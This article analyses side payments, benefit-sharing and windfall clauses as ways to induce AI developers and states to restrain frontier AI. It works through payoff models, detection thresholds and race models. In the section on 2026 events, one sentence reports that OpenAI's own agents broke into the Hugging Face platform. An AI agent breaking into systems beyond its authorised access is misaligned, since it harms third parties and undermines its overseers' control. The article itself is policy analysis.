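# Benefit-Sharing and Side Payments as Incentives for AI Restraint

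## What does it mean to pay for AI restraint?

Paying for AI restraint means giving a company or state something of value, such as money, computing power, the use of a strong model or a say in decisions, so that it holds back the development of its most advanced artificial intelligence. Economists call this a side payment, meaning money, goods or concessions that one party gives another to obtain its consent or compliance. The idea comes up in debates about restraint agreements, in which companies or states make hard-to-keep promises not to develop AI beyond a set level or faster than a set pace.

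Suppose two developers with about equally strong models agree not to train anything more capable for two years. As long as both keep the agreement, each goes on selling its existing models, and both gain time to learn how to control stronger ones. But if one secretly resumes training, within a year it may have a system that its rival cannot match. It can use that system to take the rival's customers, speed up its own research and give its home government an edge over other states. The rival may end up worse off than if the two had raced. Both developers can foresee this, so each has a reason to break the agreement to get ahead, and another because it fears the other might break it first. Both reasons grow stronger with the prize gap, which is the difference in value, to one actor, between reaching the frontier first and seeing a rival do so.

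This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides do better if both hold back than if both continue, but each does better by continuing, whatever the other does. Journalists applied the term to AI companies in the summer of 2026, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It fits only if a developer gains by continuing alone. A developer convinced that nobody, itself included, could control the next model would not want to build it first, and would need only an assurance that nobody else was building it. Payments are for actors who think the danger is serious enough to justify an agreement but would still risk going ahead without one.

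Real developers are also seldom equally advanced. The leader has the most advanced AI, and a laggard is behind but could still compete. An estimate in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and 13 to 14 months behind if they could not closely follow American models and methods. If that is roughly right, a laggard that broke an agreement while the leader kept it would soon run out of new models from the leader to learn from, and would advance more slowly than its past record suggests. A leader that broke the agreement would not face this slowdown.

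The parties can reduce the gain from breaking restraint. They can punish a breach, for instance by cutting off the supply of advanced chips, or make one easier to detect. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that independent auditors verify how each company divides its compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres on which it trains and runs models. They roughly estimate that capping the share for capabilities research at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay by a year the runaway phase in which AI improves AI. The parties can also make restraint itself worth more through benefit-sharing and side payments, which give a developer something to lose by breaking the agreement.

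Events in 2026 made this question practical. In July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they openly disagreed about what the tools should be. The signatories said each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. Some companies slowed anyway. OpenAI paused model training after its own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face,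 and Anthropic made temporary slowdowns over the summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also said it was imperative to keep building smarter AI. The same day, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

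Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a three-step plan in September and restates it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The steps are outside evaluators embedded in the companies, joint pacing by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China while the United States keeps its export controls. None of them compensates a party for holding back. The lack of compensation matters more if the slowdown has to be long. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international deal is probably necessary. China would also have to want such a deal.

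### Who might pay whom

The obvious payer is the leader, and the obvious recipient a laggard that might otherwise catch up. The United States could, for example, give a rival state narrow AI models for defence against cyberattacks or engineered diseases, in return for a credible promise to stop its riskiest development and to leave American model weights alone. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model; whoever copies them has the model.)

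Payment can also go from laggard to leader. A leader that pauses gives up the most, since its advantage shrinks as others catch up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A laggard that wants the leader to wait may have to offer something in return, perhaps access to a market or a promise not to use the pause to overtake.

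Frontier states might pay states that have no frontier developer but could help or hinder an agreement. The chip supply chain runs through Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and the United States has needed all four to enforce its export restrictions. Other states could host data centres beyond the reach of an agreement. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, note that both leading powers already seek third countries' support by offering them benefits. The United States pledged $100 million for training and wider access through its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, and China made "shared benefits" a principle of its Global AI Governance Initiative. The report compares a larger bargain to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that offered civilian nuclear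 technology while trying to contain its dangers.

A government might use purchase contracts or tax relief to compensate its own companies for what a slowdown costs them. Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out. Before paying, the government would need to know that the restraint happened and that the company would not have slowed down without payment. The same post shows why this can be hard to establish. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its delayed training run, so outsiders cannot confirm the delay. The company's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, which may mean that investors welcomed the delay, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

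Finally, companies might pay the public. Under a windfall clause, a company commits in advance to give away a set share of extremely large AI profits. The company is both the payer and the party under restraint, and the hope is that winning the race becomes less attractive if the winner keeps less of the profits.

### What can be shared

Dennis and colleagues define benefit-sharing broadly as efforts to support and accelerate international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. They divide it into sharing resources, sharing access and sharing financial proceeds. Clare, Manning and Dennis give examples of each in a short summary with the same title.

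Resources are the inputs to AI development: compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train models. Several states could pool compute the way European states pool money and equipment for particle physics at CERN. Resources are the hardest item on the list to reconcile with restraint, because a recipient can use them to build the systems that an agreement forbids.

Sharing access lets others use a model without giving them the means to make one. A company might charge less in poorer countries, or a frontier state might finance exports of its AI products. The interesting case for restraint is the held model, which its developer keeps at an agreed capability ceiling or withholds from general release, but which others can still benefit from using. Governments already ration access to such models. In early summer 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply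 with US export controls, and OpenAI had to split the release of GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers (Fortune, 2026).

Financial proceeds are the money that AI earns. A company could give away profits above a threshold, or an international "AI Growth Bond" could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends among countries. Money is the most flexible benefit for the recipient, but it does the least for a government that objects to having no part in the technology.

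### Benefits and power

The broad definition of benefit-sharing covers two kinds of transfer, and the difference between them matters a great deal to rivals. Benefit-sharing in the narrower sense gives others part of what AI yields without much changing the balance of power between giver and recipient. Power-sharing gives them technology or control rights that do change it. For example, metered use of a model on the developer's own servers is benefit-sharing, while a copy of the weights is power-sharing. A veto over the release of the next model is also power-sharing, but a seat on an ethics advisory group is not.

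Money usually counts as benefit-sharing rather than power-sharing, and the $100 million American pledge plainly does. But suppose the leader pays a laggard state a thousand times as much, $100 billion, in one irrevocable transfer. This is still formally a share of the proceeds, but its effect depends on what the recipient can buy. If advanced chips are for sale, the recipient can build data centres and train models, and the leader has financed a competitor. If export controls keep the chips out of reach, the money goes to hospitals, pensions or conventional arms, and the balance in AI shifts much less. Irrevocability matters separately from size, because a leader that pays in yearly instalments keeps leverage over the recipient that it would lose by paying everything at once. A very large, irrevocable payment is therefore power-sharing in most circumstances. The distinction is one of degree,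 and depends on what a transfer enables and who can undo it.

Whether a deal is possible can depend on whether the leader shares power or only benefits. A state that gives up its own frontier AI programme in exchange for benefits alone has to trust a leader that will grow stronger. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break its promise. A share of power might reassure the weaker side, but the leader would give up the advantage it wanted to protect.

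### Fairness and incentives

Many who call for benefit-sharing have aims other than buying restraint. Dennis and colleagues describe two broadly altruistic motives: speeding up growth in low- and middle-income countries, and supporting technological self-determination, which is a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology on its own terms. Their third category is geopolitical and includes rewarding states for joining safety agreements and making it seem less damaging to lose an AI race.

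One transfer may serve both fairness and incentives, but the two purposes require different designs. Sharing for fairness ought to reach the people who need it most, whether or not their country could ever build a frontier model. To work as an incentive, a transfer has to go to the actors whose restraint matters, some of them already rich, and stop if they break the agreement. A developer deciding whether to cheat compares what it would have in each case, and a benefit it receives either way does not change the difference.

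Some benefits are much easier to withhold than others. In January 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all refused service to users in China, Russia and several other countries, which shows that a company can withhold a model that runs on its own servers. Nobody can take back an open model once others have downloaded it. Clare and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, which they see as a reason some benefit-sharing may be redundant. This is a bigger problem for incentives, because a threat to withhold something has no force when it is freely available. The United States shares satellite-tracking data even with China, to prevent collisions in orbit. This is sensible policy but would make a poor incentive, because cutting China off would endanger American satellites too.

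A binding promise that the winner of a race will share with the losers is a partial exception. Even without conditions, it makes winning worth less and losing less harmful, which may ease the fear of being left behind. But losers would be treated the same whether they kept the agreement or cheated, so the promise gives them no special reason to comply.

The power to withhold benefits also creates risks for the recipient. Dennis and colleagues warn that frontier states could renege, leaving countries that had planned around the benefits more dependent than before, or could use the threat of withdrawal to coerce them. Access is a good incentive when it can be revoked, but that also makes it a poor foundation for a health service. Negotiators can reduce this conflict by paying in instalments, or by placing money with a neutral third party that releases it on agreed terms. Both arrangements require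 a reliable way to detect a breach, so payment does not replace verification.

A transfer in any form has to meet two conditions. The participation condition requires that an actor prefer the agreement to an open race. The compliance condition requires that it prefer keeping the agreement to breaking it while others keep it. The compliance condition is often harder to meet, because a developer that breaks the agreement while its rivals keep it faces less competition than it would in an open race. A party may sign willingly, collect the benefits for a year and then find that breaking the agreement has become worth more than keeping it.

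## How large would a payment have to be?

A payment for restraint has to give the recipient at least as much as it loses by not racing, and it cannot cost the payer more than the payer gains. A wide range of sums may meet both requirements, or none may, depending largely on what each side believes about the race.

Call the value of an open race to one actor V. Let d be the chance that the race ends in disaster, and p the actor's chance of winning if it does not. W, L and X are the values to that actor of winning, losing and disaster. Then:

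V = (1 − d) × [pW + (1 − p)L] + dX

If R is the value of restraint and t is the payment the actor receives (a negative number if it pays), the participation condition is:

R + t ≥ V

Suppose two sides each value winning at 100, losing at 0, disaster at −100 and restraint at 10. An open race has a 0.3 chance of ending in disaster. If it doesn't, the stronger side has a 0.7 chance of winning and the weaker side a 0.3 chance. Racing is then worth 0.7 × 70 − 30 = 19 to the stronger side and 0.7 × 30 − 30 = −9 to the weaker.

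The weaker side gains 19 from an agreement, moving from −9 to 10, while the stronger side loses 9. The weaker side can therefore buy the stronger side's consent for any sum between 9 and 19. If it pays 14, the stronger side ends with 24 and the weaker with −4, and each is 5 better off than in a race. A government might find it hard to explain at home why it paid the leading side to stop and still finished below zero, even though it gained from the deal.

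The payment only transfers value between the two sides. Together they get 10 from racing and 20 from restraint, so they are bargaining over the extra 10. If restraint were worth only 4 to each, their total would be 8, and no transfer between them could make both prefer restraint to racing.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on chips that could verify or enforce limits on their own use, contains a similar calculation. Its model values cooperation at 1 for each side, and both losing and catastrophe at 0. The report suggests that winning might be worth at most 1.5 and that an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. At exactly those values, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing. The leader would therefore need concessions worth 0.08 to join the agreement,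 and the laggard could give up to 0.73 before racing became the better choice. If winning is worth 2, the leader needs 0.44 and the laggard can give up to 0.64. Once winning is worth more than about 2.2, the race is worth more in total than the agreement, so no concession can make both sides prefer the agreement. The same report says that a state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their quantity would value winning at between 2 and 10. Nobody has measured how much states value winning, and a fairly small change in that value can raise the concession the leader needs from a trivial amount to more than the laggard would be willing to give.

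These units are also hard to convert into money. If 100 units in the invented example stood for $1 trillion, the stronger side's consent would cost between $90 billion and $190 billion. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. That figure is not audited spending, but it is more than 500 times the $100 million American pledge for AI training and wider access.

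### When both sides expect to win

Now suppose the two sides no longer agree about who would probably win, and each believes its own chance is 0.7. Racing then seems worth 19 to each, or 38 in total, compared with a total of 20 for restraint. Each side would need a payment of at least 9 from the other, and neither is willing to pay anything, so no transfer between them can work. Scholars of war call this mutual optimism, in which both sides prefer to fight because each rates its own prospects highly, though at least one of them must be wrong.

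The two sides can be somewhat overoptimistic and still reach a bargain. In the example, a bargain is possible as long as their estimates of their own chances add up to no more than about 114 per cent. They could still agree if each put its chances at 57 per cent, but not if each put them at 60 per cent.

AI developers could easily make this kind of error, because each knows its own unreleased models but can only guess at its rival's. A leader also has a reason to exaggerate its chance of winning, since a higher chance would justify a larger payment. The weaker side cannot easily tell whether the leader believes its own claim. If the stronger side in the example convinced its rival that its chance was 0.8, it could claim that racing was worth 26 and ask for at least 16.

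More openness about capabilities may help, but it can also make a race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that trade safety against speed in a race for a dangerous military technology. When the states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically to win. On balance, public information makes the race less risky than private information does, except where a small lead is enough to decide the race, as many people expect with advanced AI.

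Changing the parties' beliefs about danger may be more promising. Suppose both sides still put their chance of winning at 0.7, but their estimate of the chance of disaster in a race rises from 0.30 to a little over 0.35. Racing is then worth just under 10 to each, and both prefer restraint without any payment. At the original estimate of 0.30, no transfer could achieve this. The result assumes that disaster is as bad as winning is good. If disaster is worse, an even smaller shift would be enough.

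### Paying a party that might cheat

Getting the parties to sign is only the first condition. For the compliance condition, let q be the chance that the other side detects a secret defection in time to respond. Let D be the value of defecting without detection, and C the value of defecting and getting caught. If the cheater loses its payment only on detection, the compliance condition is:

R + t ≥ (1 − q)(D + t) + qC

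or, rearranged:

q ≥ (D − R) / (D + t − C)

In the invented example, suppose an undetected defector has a 90 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent chance of disaster, because it is racing alone. Defecting is then worth 0.8 × 90 − 20 = 52. If the other side catches it, the open race resumes and the defector is sure to lose, which is worth −30. To deter defection without a payment, the chance of detection must be at least 42/82, or about 51 per cent. With a payment of 20, it must be at least 42/102, or about 41 per cent.

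Ten percentage points is a useful but modest reduction, because a secret defector keeps collecting the payment until someone notices the breach. The gain from successful cheating therefore remains 42 however large the payment is, and a larger payment only increases what the defector loses if caught. The payment would have to be 86 to bring the necessary chance of detection down to 25 per cent, and 338, more than three times the value of winning, to bring it down to 10 per cent. A larger payment can make up for mediocre detection, but no payment would suffice if there were no chance of detection at all.

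The payer must also be able to afford the payment, and 20 is already more than the weaker side's limit of 19. Paying weakens the payer's own reason to comply, because if it can stop paying once its cheating is discovered, getting caught saves it money. The table gives the chance of detection needed to keep each side from cheating, assuming for simplicity that cheating is worth the same to both.

| Payment | Detection needed to hold the recipient | Detection needed to hold the payer |
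|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 51% |
| 9 | 46% | 58% |
| 14 | 44% | 62% |
| 19 | 42% | 67% |

Within this range, any payment large enough to persuade the leader to sign also makes it harder to keep the laggard from cheating. The parties can avoid this problem by having the laggard deposit the money in advance and forfeit it for cheating. The laggard's threshold then returns to 51 per cent. Alternatively, the money could come from third countries, which would also suffer in a disaster and have no frontier programme with which to cheat.

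In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works out a fuller version of this problem for two countries that pause AI development. The model leaves out side payments but includes the cost of monitoring, which both countries must be willing to bear. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2, and an open race 1.0. A country that gets caught falls back to the open race. To deter cheating, the chance of detection must be at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent. This is lower than in the invented example, mainly because cheating gains so little over cooperation. Gan points out that detection at this threshold only deters cheating, and a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. A payment that lets the parties rely on weaker detection therefore also leaves them more exposed to a government that values winning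 more than they assumed.

In Gan's model, restraint also becomes more expensive over time. The countries' stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. If the follower started one at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch the leader, but if it started two years later, it would need only 5.7 months. The other side would have less time to notice, so it needs more intensive monitoring. By month 24, the cost of monitoring has reduced the value of cooperation to 0.7 for each country, below the 1.0 that each expects from racing. Neither country then has a surplus from which to pay the other to keep cooperating.

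An outside payer could keep the countries in the agreement. Paying each country 0.3 would cover the shortfall directly. But if a country also loses the payment when it is caught cheating, it has less reason to cheat, and the agreement needs less monitoring. Adding such a payment to Gan's formula lowers the necessary sum to about 0.16 per country, or 6 per cent of what cooperation is worth before monitoring costs. All of these values are illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides the most important of them. The more reliable lesson is that a payment is worth more to an agreement that already has some chance of catching cheats.

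### The gap between winning and losing

Payments can also change the race itself. Contest theory, the branch of economics that studies competitions for prizes, explains which payments do this. Suppose the winner gets W, the loser gets L, and effort raises a contestant's chance of winning, p. Its expected prize is:

L + p(W − L)

The contestant receives at least L whatever it does, so only the prize gap, W − L, gives it a reason to try harder. *The psychology of prizes* (2024) notes that in tournaments generally, extra effort brings a gain only where neighbouring prizes differ.

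In a simple version, each of two equal contestants wins with a probability equal to its share of total effort, and each spends a quarter of the gap between the winner's and the loser's prizes. If the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing, each spends 25. Giving both an extra 1,000 regardless of the result doesn't change what they spend. But if the winner has to hand 40 to the loser, so that they end with 60 and 40, the gap falls to 20 and each spends 5, which is four-fifths less.

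*The effect of competition in contests* (Baranski and Goel, 2024) finds that when contestants differ in ability, making prizes more unequal can either encourage or discourage effort, depending on how likely each contestant is to be an efficient one. A weak contestant may give up on a prize it has little hope of winning, and try again if the prizes become more equal. But the paper also finds that, among ways of dividing a fixed budget, winner-takes-all draws the most effort when the cost of effort rises in proportion to effort or more slowly. This supports the concern about AI races, where people often expect the winner to take nearly everything.

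Roussel and colleagues apply the idea to states that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. They extend a race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which teams skimp on safety to win. When the winner's advantage is smaller, a mutual pause can be stable even if states expect less harm from losing control. But this may not persuade the laggard to pause. In some cases the leader prefers to pause because it fears disaster and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard sees racing as its only chance to overtake. The size of the effect is more in doubt than its direction. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its figure of a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing rests on surveys of experts.

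Sharing the prize encourages participation. In the invented example, suppose the winner has to give 40 to the loser. Racing is now worth 7.8 to the stronger side and 2.2 to the weaker, so both prefer restraint at 10 and no advance payment is needed. But sharing also makes cheating harder to deter. Undetected cheating is now worth only 26.4, yet getting caught is worth −2 rather than −30, because the cheater still receives the loser's share. The chance of detection must therefore be higher than before, at about 58 per cent. If the agreement denies that share to a party caught cheating, the required chance falls to 29 per cent, much lower than with a payment of 20. Excluding cheaters therefore matters more than how generous the share is. All of this assumes that a side that has just won will hand over 40, which raises a commitment problem.

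A consolation prize can also backfire if developers have to race to win it. Suppose a developer invests as much as it can without expecting a loss. The main prize is worth 100, and an investment of x wins it with a probability of 0.5 × x/(10 + x). The developer invests 40, the point at which its expected winnings equal its costs. If there is also a second prize of 40 for a less advanced system, and the developer is always as likely to win only that prize as to win the main one, it invests 60. A 40 per cent tax on the main prize, without a second prize, would instead have reduced its investment to 20. Governments might still want a second prize to steer developers towards safer products, but in this example it speeds up the race. A payment for restraint should go to a party for not racing, or for having lost, rather than for investing in the race.

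### Rewards and penalties

Penalties might change behaviour more cheaply than payments. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares the two in an evolutionary model, where developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning the most. Each developer either takes safety precautions or skips them. Skipping them makes a developer faster, but if it wins the race it may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

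Incentives are unnecessary when the risk of disaster is very high, because careless developers do badly and others stop copying them. When the risk is low, carelessness is better for everyone. The dilemma arises at risks in between, where the group would do better if everyone were careful, but carelessness spreads. If careless developers are one and a half times as fast, this range is between about 33 and 78 per cent.

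Han and colleagues then let careful developers spend some of their own speed either to slow down careless rivals or to speed up other careful developers. In the dilemma range, penalties generally reduce carelessness at least as well as rewards. Penalties can help even when the punisher loses as much speed as the target. Rewards help only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses, and they beat penalties only when the giver gives up a lot of speed and the recipient gains far more. But strong penalties also suppress risk-taking when the risk is low and the group would benefit from speed, a side effect that rewards do not have. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards while the level of risk is unknown, and penalties once it is clearly high.

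This does not show whether side payments would work, because the incentives in the model change the speed of development and involve no money. The model's reward makes a careful developer faster, whereas a payment for restraint is meant to slow development. The disaster in the model also harms only the careless developer, while the case for a restraint agreement is that a disaster would harm everyone.

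One result does carry over to states. Careful developers who pay for rewards always do worse than those who leave the paying to others, so rewarders remain rare. States that would benefit from a rival's restraint are likewise tempted to let others fund it. A common institution with its own budget could help. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, cite earlier work on cooperation in general, in which an institution first rewards cooperators and switches to punishing defectors once enough of the population cooperates. This did better than rewards or penalties alone. For AI restraint, that would mean paying states to join an agreement and penalising them if they later break it, which roughly matches the difference between the participation and compliance conditions.

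### Is sharing cheap?

The examples so far treat value as proportional to the prize, so 60 is worth six-tenths of 100. But wealth has diminishing value, and the first million changes a life more than the tenth. If AI makes the world enormously richer, the winner might lose very little of what it cares about by giving away half of the gains. Drexler (2018) made this argument in a talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and a later article of the same name sets it out in detail. The name combines "utopia" with the name of the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A Paretotopian outcome leaves almost everyone better off and almost no one worse off.

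The article uses a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling of wealth is worth the same. Suppose two actors each start with half of the world's resources. If total resources grow by 50 per cent, an equal split gives each a gain of 0.41 on this scale. An actor that grabs 90 per cent gains 0.99, more than twice as much. If resources instead grow a thousandfold, an equal split gives each a gain of 6.9, and grabbing 90 per cent gives 7.5, only about 9 per cent more.

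Suppose grabbing might start a conflict that leaves the greedy actor with no gain. With 50 per cent growth, the grab is still worth trying unless the chance of conflict exceeds 59 per cent. With thousandfold growth, a chance of 8 per cent is enough to deter it. This is the strongest argument that benefit-sharing is affordable, because a leader that expects immense wealth can promise a large share of it and give up little.

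The article acknowledges in a footnote, however, that on a logarithmic scale the difference between half and 90 per cent is the same in both cases, about 0.59. Greed looks less attractive only in comparison with the much larger gain that both actors receive anyway. According to contest theory, only the risk of losing that common gain should affect effort, not the gain itself. The article argues that people judge outcomes relative to their current position, and would care far more about doubling an ordinary income than about doubling a vast fortune. That is plausible for personal consumption but less obvious for a government, which may compare its future resources with a rival's rather than with its own past.

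This comparison leads to the main objection, which international relations scholars call the problem of relative gains. A state may care about its position as well as its wealth, because a rival that grows faster can later threaten it. Some founders may care more about being first than about being richer. The article concedes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic" for its argument.

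In the invented example, suppose each side counts every unit its rival gains as a loss of half a unit to itself. The range of workable payments shrinks from between 9 and 19 to between about 12.3 and 15.7. If each side counts its rival's gains as equal losses to itself, only a payment of exactly 14 remains workable. That payment gives the stronger side a lead of 28, the same lead it would have expected from racing. Two such rivals have nothing to gain from an agreement, because they value only the difference between them, which a disaster that hurts both equally does not change.

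Real governments want to survive, so this extreme case is unlikely. But even the milder cases assume that a lead in money is as good as a lead in AI. If a state wants control over the technology, or security against a rival that has it, more money may not help it get either. In Gan's example, a country values control four times as much as everything else it gains by surviving, though he chose that ratio for illustration. If money could never be worth more than 8 to the stronger side, no sum could make up for a loss of 9.

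Diminishing value also works against the payer, because the governments and founders whose restraint matters most are among the hardest to influence with money. A winner rich enough to find sharing cheap is likely to be dealing with other rich actors, to whom an extra billion also means little. Payments would have more influence on poor states, but most of those have no frontier programme to give up.

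## Would a windfall clause make AI companies race less?

A windfall clause is a company's advance promise to share any enormous profits it makes from AI. Such a promise could make a race safer, but it gives companies little reason to stop at an agreed capability ceiling and may even give them a reason not to stop. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Windfall Clause* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the idea. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, develops it in the most detail.

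The report suggests treating annual profits of at least 1 per cent of world output as a windfall. Its illustrative schedule works like an income tax, with a higher rate on each successive slice of profit:

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of that slice given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company whose profits equalled 2 per cent of world output would give away about 10 per cent of them. Even if its profits equalled all of world output, it would give away only 47 per cent. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco had profits above the 0.1 per cent threshold.

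The clause would be a binding contract between the company and a separate body that distributes the money. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American directors could sign one without breaching their duty to act in the company's interests, because courts judge a decision by its expected cost when the directors made it. They imagine a company that in 2019 had a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year, but the expected cost in 2019, discounted at 10 per cent a year, was $649 million. They compare this to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were a reasonable award at the time and later brought him more than $5.3 billion.

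This defence weakens as a windfall gets closer. If a company had a 10 per cent chance of owing the same $488 billion a year starting in ten years, the expected cost would be about $170 billion. Its directors would find that much harder to justify to shareholders. O'Keefe and colleagues call the project time-sensitive because a company with a clear prospect of a windfall is less likely to sign.

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause mainly out of concern for fairness. They wanted to compensate people who lose their jobs to AI, spread its wealth more widely, ease the economic transition and strengthen the norm of developing AI for the common good. They did not aim to slow a race. The closest they came was a remark in an earlier conference paper, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), that sharing benefits internationally could reduce hostile competition for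 them. The payment schedule is even meant to preserve most of the incentive to compete, by ensuring that a signatory always gains from earning more and can keep up with companies that have not signed.

### Cutting safety to win

The argument that a windfall clause might also reduce racing comes from a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a level of capability, which determines how fast it could build a transformative AI without any precautions, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster.

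A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a successful AI, the other teams each get 1 minus their "enmity". Enmity is the prize gap, and it ranges from 0, for a team that does not care who wins, to 1, for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two companies know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader takes full precautions, the laggard can overtake it by setting its own safety just below 0.8. Winning this way is worth almost 0.8 to the laggard, compared with 0.5 if it lets the leader win. To be sure of staying ahead, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.4. The laggard then gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from losing, and would get no more from winning, because it would have to cut its own safety to 0.2.

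In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In this example there is a 60 per cent chance of disaster, although both companies understand the danger and neither wants a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues also find that extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, and that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own.

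### What a pledge changes

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to this model a pledge by every company to give the same share of the prize to good causes. "Donation enmity" measures how much the companies would mind these donations. At 0, they value a donation as much as winning the money themselves, and at 1 they consider it as bad as a disaster.

With a donation enmity of 0.3, each company values a donated dollar at 70 cents, whichever company donates it. The pledge therefore takes something from the winner and gives something to the loser, which narrows the gap between them. The leader's safety becomes:

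safety = lead × (1 − pledge × donation enmity) / (enmity × (1 − pledge))

For a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 and a donation enmity of 0.3, this gives:

| Share pledged | Leader's safety | Value to winner | Value to loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 68% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

At 68 per cent, the winner gives away most of its prize and still ends up twice as well off as without the clause, because it no longer risks losing everything in a disaster. The loser ends up more than three times as well off as without the clause. Pledging more costs the winner money without making anyone safer.

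The 2020 schedule would do far less. A company with profits of 2 per cent of world output would give away about 10 per cent, which would raise safety in this example from 0.40 to 0.43. The schedule doesn't reach 68 per cent at any level of profit. To make much difference to this race, a clause would have to be much steeper than the one O'Keefe and colleagues sketched.

Bova and colleagues call this a "late" clause because the companies already know who is ahead when they sign. They also study an "early" clause, which companies sign before they know. For two companies with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, an open race has an average disaster risk of 23 per cent and is worth about 0.58 to each. If both pledge everything, neither has a reason to cut safety, and each gets 1 minus its donation enmity. Both should therefore be willing to pledge everything as long as donation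 enmity is no higher than about 0.4.

A more dangerous race makes the clause more attractive. With five companies instead of two, the same formulas put the average risk of disaster at 45 per cent, and the limit on donation enmity rises to about 0.67. Companies would then sign even if they disliked the donations more than a rival's victory. But a leader far enough ahead to take full precautions anyway only loses by signing. At an enmity of 0.5, this means a lead of 0.5 or more. The clause therefore suits a close race best, such as the one among American frontier companies.

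### If only some companies sign

Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only when every competitor has signed. This protects a company from being the only one bound, but a single refusal leaves everyone without a clause. A new competitor that appears after the others have signed might have the same effect.

A leader could also sign alone. If the leader in the example pledged 68 per cent and the laggard pledged nothing, the same equations would give a safety level of 0.55. The leader's payoff would rise only from 0.40 to 0.44, because the laggard could still keep the whole prize if it overtook the leader.

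That small gain is easily lost. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that investors may prefer companies that haven't signed, since those can offer higher returns. If signing cost the leader enough investment to cut its lead from 0.20 to 0.18, it would be worse off than if it hadn't signed. More responsible companies might also be more likely to sign, so the clause could handicap the companies its supporters most want to win.

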